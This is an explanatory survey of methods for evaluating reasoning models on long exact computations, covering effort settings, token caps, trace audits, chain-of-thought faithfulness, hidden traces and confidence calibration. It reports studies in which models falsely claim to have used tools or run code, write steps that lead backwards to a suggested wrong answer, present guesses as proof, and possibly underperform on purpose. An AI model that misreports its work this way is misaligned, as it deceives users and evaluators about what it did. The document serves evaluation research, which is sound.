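Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has four effort levels and can write up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It also has a mode that adjusts the amount of reasoning to the apparent difficulty of the task. This mode could assign too little reasoning to a long multiplication because every step is simple, so evaluators should use a fixed effort level when they test long multiplication.

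A model that succeeds only at high effort can do the task, but the evaluator doesn't know whether the setting made it reason better or just for longer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated these possibilities in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by comparing two runs of the same question at the same number of tokens. If a run hadn't finished by then, they ended its reasoning and checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability.

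The researchers first let OpenAI's gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort, and cut off the high-effort run at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. A second comparison suggests that this was mainly because the models stopped sooner at lower effort, not because they reasoned better per token. When the researchers cut off every run at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Pairs in which both were still reasoning added between −1.0 and +3.2 points to the overall difference. High effort could be more accurate when the models had enough tokens to finish.

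Telling Qwen3-14B that it had a limited number of tokens shortened its traces by 12–17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On one test, the median trace stayed between 881 and 929 tokens whether the stated limit was 512 or 16,384. Asking for a concise, early answer worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points. The gain was 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished, which suggests that the instruction changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point.

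The main comparisons used multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science. The measure doesn't carry over directly to long exact computations, because half of a scientific argument may already favour the right option, while two of the four rows in a multiplication don't give the product. For Hanoi, an evaluator could count the correct moves in the first 5,000 tokens. If the low-effort and high-effort runs both reach about move 450 by then, and the low-effort run stops there, the effort setting has affected only how long the model continues.

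### Answers from a trace that was cut short

Limiting tokens can create failures that look like poor reasoning. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models used on mathematics problems, then limited each model to between 10% and 70% of its usual number. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half its usual tokens, but 53% when instructed to answer without any reasoning. Grok 4.1 was much less sensitive to the limits, scoring at least 80% with 30% of its usual tokens.

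Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model. But many runs may have reached the token limit before giving an answer, and the paper doesn't describe separately asking the model for an answer after its reasoning was cut off. The low scores could therefore reflect missing answers as well as wrong ones.

Partial reasoning looks more useful when evaluators always obtain an answer. In Carlon and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on one set of questions without reasoning, 60.0% when they stopped its reasoning at 512 tokens, and 76.6% at 8,192. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that accuracy rises as the model gets further through its reasoning. These studies don't refute the result in *Broken Chains*, which used different models and tested school and competition mathematics. Counting the runs in *Broken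 Chains* that ended without an answer would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from stopping the model before it answered.

Forcing an answer works badly for long exact computations. If an evaluator stops a multiplication after two rows and demands a number, the model has to guess the rest, so the test produces the unsupported answer it was meant to detect. Recording the cut-off as a separate category and letting the run continue works better.

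Even then, more tokens may not repair an earlier mistake. Carlon and colleagues took traces that were heading for a wrong answer and let Qwen3-14B continue them. The model reached the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, compared with 20.0% to 30.1% when it had to answer immediately. It kept its original wrong answer in roughly 36% to 56% of the continuations. When a run still fails under a higher cap, the evaluator should check for an error before the point where the original run was cut off.

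### Why token counts are a poor measure of effort

A long trace can contain little progress. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six reasoning models on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The models' failed traces were typically about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Much of this gap arises because harder puzzles take longer and produce more failures. But on the same puzzle, successful model traces were still about 21% shorter than failed ones, while successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. The models' failed traces also contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "actually". On a test of relational reasoning, they contained more repeated phrases.

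The data include only one trace per model for each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. A weaker model that always writes more could produce part of the pattern. Wang left out arithmetic because the reasoning models got nearly all of it right. A model can also always try another idea on a grid puzzle, whereas a list of 1,023 moves has a known length. The results show that models don't generally write less when they are failing, but a model might still persist on a puzzle and abandon a long list.

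Trace length can also be out of proportion to the work a problem requires. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a sum, a squaring problem and a combination of the two. The model used about 300 more tokens on the squaring problem than on the combination, and was less accurate on the squaring problem. They also tested whether models use as many tokens on a pair of unrelated mathematics questions as on the two questions separately. Across 250 pairs and ten openly available models, the typical gap was 32% to 53% of the combined total for the separate questions.

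This measure doesn't show whether the models wrote too much or too little on the pairs. Some of the gap must also be noise, because each average length comes from only eight runs. If run lengths vary by half their average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17%.

The researchers also built 40 tasks that are closer to long exact computations. Each repeats an operation, such as updating a matrix by a fixed rule, between 1 and 30 times. In nine of the ten models, the traces almost always grew longer as the number of operations increased. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, tended to write less on the longer language tasks. The researchers tested no proprietary models because of the cost, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

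So the shrinking traces in the Apple experiments are not a general response to more steps, at least up to 30. But the correlation the researchers used depends only on the order of the lengths. A model that wrote 100 tokens for one operation and 200 for 30 operations could have a perfect correlation while skipping most of the work.

A short trace can also be complete. On the Tower of Hanoi, a model that redraws all three pegs after every move needs several times as many tokens to make the same progress as one that lists only the moves. Evaluators can measure effort better by counting the correct steps and noting where the first error occurs than by counting tokens.

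### Why a model might stop early

Wang describes stopping as a comparison of benefit and cost. If V(s) is the value of the best answer available in state s, and κ is the cost of one more step, it makes sense to continue when

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ

where E stands for the expected value. For a puzzle with all-or-nothing grading, this rule looks only one step ahead and gives poor advice. A list with 501 correct moves scores zero, just like a list with 500, so every move except the last appears worthless. A sensible solver has to consider all the remaining work. If n moves remain and a complete solution is worth R, finishing pays when

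p^n · R > n · κ

With a per-step accuracy of 0.999, the chance of success is 36% at the start and 59% after 500 correct moves, when roughly half the moves remain. Someone who finds the puzzle worth starting should therefore not quit halfway, unless they notice an error or run out of room. A low chance of success could explain a refusal at the start, but it is a poor explanation for a list that stops after 60 correct moves.

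Developers may also penalise long outputs during training to save time and money, which could teach a model to stop early even when the user wants the full result. A user who saw Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stop despite explicit instructions suspects this is the cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, which it could also have learned from training in which running out ended the task. Lawsen similarly suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. DeepSeek-R1 may have searched for a hidden pattern because reasoning models train on many mathematics problems that have a clever solution. None of these tests can rule out that a model is underperforming on purpose.

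| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalised length | Ask the model to copy out a finished list of 1,023 moves, and tell it that the list fits | It still stops early |
| The model misjudges its limit | State the true cap and the length of the full solution | It completes the solution |
| The model expects a shortcut | Say that no shortcut exists | It stops looking for patterns and carries out the steps |
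| The model expects to fail | Offer credit for every correct move | It writes more moves |

The copying test needs the statement about room because a model that misjudges its limit would also stop early when copying. Stating the cap may have no effect even if the model stops because it misjudged its limit, since Qwen3-14B largely ignored the numbers it received. Promising partial credit also has a drawback, because it tells the model that an incomplete answer is acceptable.

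The coding experiment is the best evidence here that low expected success causes quitting. Most runs that quit when given 258 errors made no repairs, as one would expect if the task didn't seem worth starting. Partial credit led many more runs to start. The number of errors was the same under both grading rules, so the post's description of quitting as a reflex triggered by the large number of errors can't be the whole explanation.

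Developers could test the effect of a length penalty more directly by training two copies of the same model, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing how many of the 1,023 moves each writes.

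## What reasoning traces and model internals show about skipped work

Changing the prompt or the token cap shows what a model can do under other conditions, but an evaluator has to read the reasoning trace to find out what it did in a particular run. A program can do most of the reading, because a long exact computation has a known correct state after every step. But a model can compute something without writing it down, or write a step and not use it, so researchers have also examined models' internals as they do arithmetic.

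### A trace audit on ten numbers

A trace audit compares what the model wrote with what the procedure requires:

1. Compute the correct state after every step with an ordinary program.
2. Match each state in the trace to a step, using its label, its position and the numbers the model combined.
3. Recompute every written step from the state written just before it.
4. Record the step coverage and the first-error position.
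5. Check whether the final answer follows from the last written state.

Suppose the task is to add 47, 38, 65, 29, 84, 56, 73, 18, 92 and 35, one at a time. The correct running totals are 47, 85, 150, 179, 263, 319, 392, 410, 502 and 537. The four traces in this table are constructed examples.

| Answer | Totals in the trace | Step coverage | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 527 | 47, 85, 150, 179, 253, 309, 382, 400, 492, 527 | 10 of 10 | Step 5 |
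| 533 | 47, 85, 150, 179, "adding the rest", 498, 533 | 6 of 10 | Somewhere in steps 5 to 9 |
| 537 | 47, 85, 150, 179, "adding the rest", 502, 537 | 6 of 10 | None found |
| 573 | All ten correct totals | 10 of 10 | Copying the answer |

The model that answered 527 dropped a carry when it added 84 to 179. Its last six totals are all wrong, but five of them follow correctly from the previous total. Recomputing each step from the previous total therefore finds a single execution slip, whereas comparing the totals with the correct ones would count six errors.

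The answer 533 is closer to the correct one, but the trace supports it less. The trace goes from 179 to 498 without showing the five additions in between. The last addition, 498 + 35, is correct, so the end of the trace looks sound. An evaluator should record the answer as unsupported, but note that the network may have attempted the five additions internally and made a mistake.

The run with the same gap and the right answer would pass an ordinary test. A guess would rarely be exactly 502, so the correct total is some evidence that the model did the missing additions internally. That is plausible for five numbers, since the best models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments could handle about that many without written steps. If the gap were 500 numbers, a correct total would more likely come from a tool or from working that the trace leaves out. In the last run, the model did all the additions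 but swapped two digits in its reply, giving 573, so it made a copying error.

Real traces are messier. A model might add 47 and 73 first because they make 120, which matches none of the expected totals. The audit then has to check each written equation and whether the model used every number exactly once. If a model starts again halfway, the evaluator should keep both attempts and follow the one that leads to the answer. Searching for the number 85 by itself isn't enough, because short numbers turn up by chance. Evaluators can test the program by deleting lines from complete traces and seeing whether it finds the gaps. They can't detect most of these problems by counting step labels, as Panda and colleagues did.

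### Answers that differ from the trace

The last stage of the audit is necessary because replies don't always agree with the reasoning that precedes them. The FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence measured how often they disagree in its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The team gave reasoning models 41 questions from university courses and about 20 word puzzles, four times each. A typical puzzle asks for a capital city whose letters rearrange into the name of a drug. The team then used GPT-4.1-mini to label features of each reasoning trace, including whether the reply gave a different answer and whether the trace indicated a guess.

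| Model | Answer differs, course questions | Answer differs, puzzles | Trace indicates a guess, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 14.9% | 28.4% |
| Magistral Medium | 8.0% | 6.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.6% | 10.1% | 75.9% |

In most models, the reply rarely contradicted the trace outright. Guessing was much more common, and the replies often didn't disclose it. On the puzzles, the certainty of the reply didn't match that of the trace in 35% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 94% of Qwen3-235B's. In those cases, someone who read only the reply would mistake a guess for a result. Guessing is a reasonable way to approach a word puzzle, which has no fixed procedure, so we can't infer from these rates how often the same models would guess at a long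 sum.

The ratings are also rough. The team checked a sample by hand and found very few clear errors, but did not report how often people and GPT-4.1-mini agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.9% is only about 11 replies, and the team could see only summaries of its traces. In one of Gemini's puzzle runs, the summary ended with a wrong solution, but the reply gave the correct one, which did not appear in the summary. Either the model found the answer after its reasoning ended or the summary left it out.

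### Shortcuts presented as proof

A trace can agree with its answer and still skip the work. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace doesn't contain that examination.

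The researchers chose 215 problems with answers that are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched on, answer eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model later admitted this. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged solution and confirmed shortcuts in 13 of 69 correct solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 5 of 114 with it. The counts were 3 of 79 for DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1.

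These rates depend heavily on the manual review. When the researchers repeated the process with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, it flagged 26 of the 114 solutions written with thinking, apparently before any manual check. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but that is weak evidence of reliability because shortcuts are so rare. Claude's solutions with thinking contained 3,726 steps and only 10 confirmed shortcuts, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.7% of the time. However, both judges found fewer shortcuts in the reasoning models than in the others.

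Evaluators who want to know how often a model skips work have to audit its wrong answers as well as its correct ones, because checking only the correct ones misses most of the skipping. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, two more times on each of the 13 problems where it had taken a shortcut. It took a shortcut again in 17 of the 26 new runs, and 12 of those 17 ended with a wrong answer.

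A separate part of the study shows a risk in giving models more tokens for thinking. The researchers asked factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether one place lies further south than another. With 1,024 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to give a definite answer at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the longer traces sometimes contained invented reasons for a definite answer. On a long computation, more thinking tokens could likewise lead a model to give an unsupported answer instead of refusing.

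*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) looked for skipped work in a larger set of 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. GPT-4o marked whether each trace contained a shortcut (skipping necessary steps), a lucky guess (a right answer from wrong reasoning) or one of several other failures. Three other models also labelled 600 of the mathematics traces. Averaged over all labels, each agreed with GPT-4o 84% to 89% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A manual check of 120 traces agreed with GPT-4o much more closely, but it covered six behaviours, such as self-correction, rather than the failures.

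On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning models still gave the right answer in 40.8% of the traces with at least one failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. Nyandwi and colleagues call this recovery, but part of it involves no repair, because lucky guesses count as failures and are correct by definition. In a long computation, the audit can separate repairs from lucky guesses because a repaired error leaves a corrected state in the trace.

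Skipping steps isn't always a fault. To multiply 98 by 14, a sensible person takes 14 × 100 and subtracts 28. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice problems, some with a shortcut like this and some without. When asked only to reason step by step, the five models tested took the available shortcut in fewer than 40% of replies on four-digit numbers, and more often as the numbers got longer. When told to use intuition and easy calculations, they also estimated on problems with no shortcut, which lowered their accuracy on those problems by up to 12 points. For the audit, this means accepting 1,400 − 28 as full working and rejecting 100 × 14 when the task asks for an exact product.

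### Finding out when the answer stopped changing

If a model reaches its answer early and then writes the remaining steps for show, cutting the trace short shouldn't change the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* tests this by cutting each trace after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its tokens, giving the partial trace back to the model, and making it answer at once with a single letter. It records the probability of every answer option at each cut.

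On graduate-level science questions, the five models scored between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with the complete trace. Scores rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. To check that the trace's content mattered and not just its length, the researchers replaced the trace with other text of equal length.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy against no trace, in points |
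|---|---|
| Its own complete trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

So these models did use what they had written, at least on multiple-choice questions. In the sum of ten numbers, a model that works step by step should almost never be able to give 537 after the fourth total. If it can, it has already added the rest internally. If it gives 533 both at that point and at the end, the later steps didn't produce the answer.

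Editing the trace is a more direct test. An evaluator could change 179 to 189 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the written total will end at 547. One that still ends at 537 either corrected for the change, which the new text may show, or got its answer without using the written total. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends such causal checks and reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat written reasoning as a way to interpret the model.

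Tests of whether written steps affect the answer often find some that make little difference. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answers. It also describes work at New York University in which strings of dots served in place of readable reasoning. A step can have little effect because it repeats an earlier one, so these results don't mean that a model could skip half the steps in a running sum. Still, a trace that includes every step shows only that the model wrote them. The theory of serial work rules out dots as a substitute for written steps in some long computations, but not in all.

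### Calculators and programs that never ran

A model can also hide skipped work by claiming that a tool did it. The FlagEval team ran its models without web search or other tools, but some traces still described using them. On the word puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely claimed to have used a tool in 5.0% of its runs and to have searched the web in 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made each of these false claims in 4.1% of its runs. No other model made either one in more than 1.3%. In the puzzle run with the unexplained right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have written a program to test the candidates.

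A false claim to have run code is one of the easier failures to confirm. The software that runs the model records its tool calls, and if the record is empty, no code ran. The evaluator still has to look for written steps, because a model might add ten numbers correctly itself and then say it used Python.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, answered a problem involving a cosine. They used attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contributed to an output. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model's written reasoning described using a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed, and the guess was wrong. On an easier problem, the graph and the written reasoning agreed.

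The researchers also gave the model the harder problem with a suggested answer and asked it to check the result. The model wrote out steps that led to the suggested answer, which was wrong. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Finding a step that leads to a chosen result still takes some computation, so IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* goes too far when it says that "no actual computation had taken place".

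A trace audit can miss that a model worked backwards from a suggested answer. Suppose a user suggests that the ten numbers add up to 540. The last number is 35, so the total before it would have to be 505, and the model could write 410 + 92 = 505. The trace has all ten steps and one wrong addition, so the evaluator would classify the error as an execution slip. The evaluator can check this by running the task again with another suggestion, or none. If the error changes to fit each suggestion, it isn't an ordinary slip.

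These graphs describe a few prompts given to one model. They show that a model can write an account of work it didn't do, but not how often this happens.

### Why the middle digits go wrong

When a trace is missing, the wrong answer itself can provide a clue. Wrong products often have correct first and last digits, and Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, explain the pattern by what each digit depends on. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as a₀, a₁, a₂ and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. For digit k of the product,

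sum for column k = all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

column total = this sum + the carry from column k − 1

The model writes the last digit of the column total and carries the rest. For 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the columns are as follows.

| Digit of the product, from the right | Products to add | Their sum | Total with carry | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 2 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
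| 3rd | 3 | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| 4th | 4 | 48 | 49 | 9 |
| 5th | 3 | 23 | 27 | 7 |
| 6th | 2 | 15 | 17 | 7 |
| 7th | 1 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 8th | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last digit of the answer depends only on 1 × 5. The fifth digit from the right depends on three products and a carry that depends on ten more. The first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers, but rounding is usually enough to find it. Here, 8,000 × 5,000 is 40,000,000, which starts with 4. Rounding doesn't help with the middle digits because it discards the information they depend on.

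Bai and colleagues trained a very small, two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples without written steps. It wrote the digits from right to left. It first learned the last two digits and the first one, then the third from the right, and it never learned the other four. About 81% of its digits were correct, but only about 1% of its products. If the errors had fallen on digits at random, about 19% of the products (0.81⁸) would have been correct. The lower rate is what one would expect if the model lacked a method for certain positions. A model with 12 layers did no better.

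The researchers then trained the same two-layer network in a different way, starting with written steps and removing eight tokens of them each round until none were left. This model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps, so its step coverage was zero.

To find out how it did this, they tried to read the column totals from the network's internal state with a linear probe, a simple formula. The probe was much more accurate on this model than on the one that failed. The first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed for each column. When the researchers trained a new network to predict the column totals as well as the answer, it reached 99% without seeing written steps.

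This is the clearest evidence that a missing step may still have taken place. It also suggests testing for skipped work by probing for the intermediate totals, since a model that contains them probably computed them. But this requires access to the network's internals, and a total could be present without affecting the answer. A network can also compute an answer without forming column totals. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb rather than a learned algorithm. One rule might favour results between 150 and 180 and another results that end in 4, and enough of these rules can pick out a single number. Some combinations will determine an answer's approximate size and last digit but not its middle digits.

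*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the view that multiplication requires a model to connect distant digits. It argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Both accounts can be right, because a middle digit depends on many earlier products in any layout, but with a good layout their effect can be carried forward in small steps. The failure of Bai and colleagues' first network therefore reflects how it represented and learned the task, and doesn't show that networks in general can't multiply.

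The frontier models in Mohsenvand's comparison correctly multiplied 20-digit numbers, although the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. Bai and colleagues also mention a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy even though it was trained without written steps.

The digit pattern still helps sort wrong answers. A single digit that is 1 too low suggests a missed carry, while several wrong digits between correct outer ones suggest that the model estimated the answer and computed only the last digits exactly. Neither inference is safe alone, since a mistake in shifting or copying a row can also change several digits.

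### When the trace is hidden

The audit requires the original trace, which outsiders cannot get for many of the strongest models. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. Even the reasoning that OpenAI released with a well-known proof in 2026 was a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary of a running sum may omit totals that the model wrote, or make the calculation look neater than it was.

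This also makes it hard to know whether the older findings still hold. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. The article gives no data to support this. The researchers it quotes accept that results from small open models may not apply to the newest products.

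Evaluators can partly solve this problem by asking for the intermediate states in the reply. An audit can then check them, although the model may have written them after settling on the answer. If the provider reports how many hidden tokens a run used, evaluators can also check whether there were enough to write out every step. The schoolbook method takes roughly 800 steps to multiply two 20-digit numbers, so a run that used 200 tokens can't have written them all out. With 20,000 tokens it could have, but it may have used them for something else.

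## Confidence measures and abstention

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence in its answer even when the provider hides the reasoning trace. This could help sort failures, because a model should be less confident in the middle digits of a product if it guessed them than if it computed them. Confidence also matters for abstention, since a model can decline the right tasks only if it can roughly predict which ones it will get wrong.

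Evaluators can measure a model's confidence in three ways. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. Stated confidence is the model's reply when asked how sure it is. Sample agreement is the share of repeated runs that end in the most common answer.

Access to token probabilities varies by model. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, left out Claude models because Anthropic released no token probabilities at the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

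### Why confident tokens don't make a confident answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9995, the whole list has a probability of 0.9995^2,550, or about 28%.

Average token probability, like per-step accuracy, can hide a single weak point. One token with a probability of 0.5 among 2,549 nearly certain ones halves the probability of the whole list but leaves the average at 0.9998. Evaluators looking for slips should therefore check the least certain tokens as well as the average.

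Even the product only measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. After a wrong carry, a model may continue adding correctly from the wrong total, with a high probability on every token. An error from random sampling shows up as an unlikely token, but if the model's most likely token is itself wrong, the probabilities may not reveal the error. In a reasoning model, the final answer often just copies a result from the trace, so its tokens can be nearly certain even if the calculation was unreliable.

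### Calibration error and AUROC

To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, such as 70–80%, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers:

calibration error = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |accuracy in g − average confidence in g|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. A calibration error of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

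AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and count a tie as half:

AUROC = P(confidence in right > confidence in wrong) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one.

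Suppose a model has a per-step accuracy of 0.995 and never repairs an error. By the compounding formula, it solves the eight-disk puzzle in 0.995^255, or about 28%, of its runs, so a calibrated model should state about 28% confidence in its full list of moves. A stated confidence of 99.5% would be right for a single move but more than 70 percentage points too high for the list.

A model that gets about 28% of its lists right and states 28% confidence on every run has almost no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong lists. Another model with the same accuracy might state 60% after every correct list and 50% after every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is about 47 points. The first model's confidence can help someone decide whether to rely on a list, while the second model's can help an evaluator decide which lists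 to check.

### What each failure should look like

The theory of slips and shortcuts suggests the following patterns, which are expectations rather than measurements.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Perhaps one unlikely token at the slip | About the true success rate, if calibrated | Wrong answers differ |
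| A step the model always gets wrong | Possibly high throughout | Possibly high | The same wrong answer |
| An unsupported answer from a fixed shortcut | Possibly high throughout | Possibly high | The same wrong answer |
| An unsupported answer from a guess | Low on the guessed digits | Possibly high | Wrong answers differ |

The most common answer can be correct even when few runs agree. If slips are independent, two wrong lists should rarely match, because each run can go wrong at any of 255 moves. In ten runs at a 28% success rate, about three should give the correct list and the other seven should all differ, so agreement is only about 30%. Yet about four in five sets of ten runs would contain at least two correct lists, and these would be the only ones that match, provided that the correct runs all use the shortest solution.

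By contrast, if a model always takes the same shortcut, rounding both factors the same way and filling in the digits by the same rule, ten runs can all give the same wrong product. But o4-mini also repeated its mistakes on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, where voting barely helped, even though it attempted each move. A repeated wrong answer therefore suggests that the errors share a cause, but it does not show whether the model skipped the work.

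The positions where sampled answers differ can help evaluators tell slips from guesses. Products with independent slips should agree on most digits, while guesses are more likely to agree only on the first and last few.

### Uncertainty along the trace

Thoria and colleagues tested whether token probabilities reveal when a run goes wrong. They gave nine models questions in school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. At each token, they computed five measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace.

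A simple statistical classifier used these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The researchers scored its predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most failures and raises few false alarms. If an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace, they called the result a committed failure, reasoning that the model was already on a wrong path. If the whole trace predicted failure best, they called the result persistent uncertainty.

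The researchers found committed failure in 14 of 23 configurations and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. They started with 20 pairs of a model and a question set, and split one pair into four levels of difficulty. Of the other 19 pairs, 11 showed committed failure, but the researchers rated nine of these as weak because the 95% interval for the early advantage included zero. One of the clearest cases is Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where the score was 0.43 using the first 256 tokens and 0.37 using the whole trace. Pooled over all 14 committed configurations, the early advantage was only 0.013.

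Thoria and colleagues report that the early advantage was positive in all 14 committed configurations, as their theory predicts. This result was guaranteed, because they counted a configuration as committed only if its early advantage was positive. They also chose the best early window using the same data they measured the advantage on, which tends to exaggerate it.

They compared these signals with sample agreement on the science questions, which are multiple-choice. With 15 runs per question, agreement predicted failure much better, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42 for the uncertainty of a single run. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but no gain was clearly different from zero. Under the theory, agreement should be unreliable when a model commits early to a wrong path. Yet agreement also did better for Gemma 4 31B, the only one of the three models with a committed pattern on these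 questions, though the pattern was weak.

None of the four question sets consists of long exact computations, where the labels could mean something else. A slip can come at any point in the 255-move list, but the first 2,048 tokens end at about move 205, so the whole trace would probably predict failure best. The method would then label this "persistent uncertainty", even if the model was unsure at only one move. Evaluators would have to compare the labels with known first-error positions before using them to tell slips from shortcuts.

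### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

A model can state high confidence in an answer because it has good evidence for it or because it is inclined to stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a two-stage test to separate these reasons. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

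In four models without reasoning traces, stated confidence only weakly separated right from wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Token probabilities did better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Token probabilities showed no clear difference between the two. In reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

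Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even though some of its confident answers are wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without traces, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

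Probes of Gemma 4 31B's internal state showed the same pattern. A linear probe on the state just after the answer, before the model had the option to abstain, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94. The best probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

If this carries over to arithmetic, high stated confidence in a 40-digit product would be weak evidence that the model had carried out the multiplication. The evidence is less direct for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over the trace and the answer token's probability is a poor measure of how good the model's evidence was. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare them.

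### Whether confidence causes abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models factual questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Abstaining reduced its right answers by 34 percentage points and its wrong answers by 23, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

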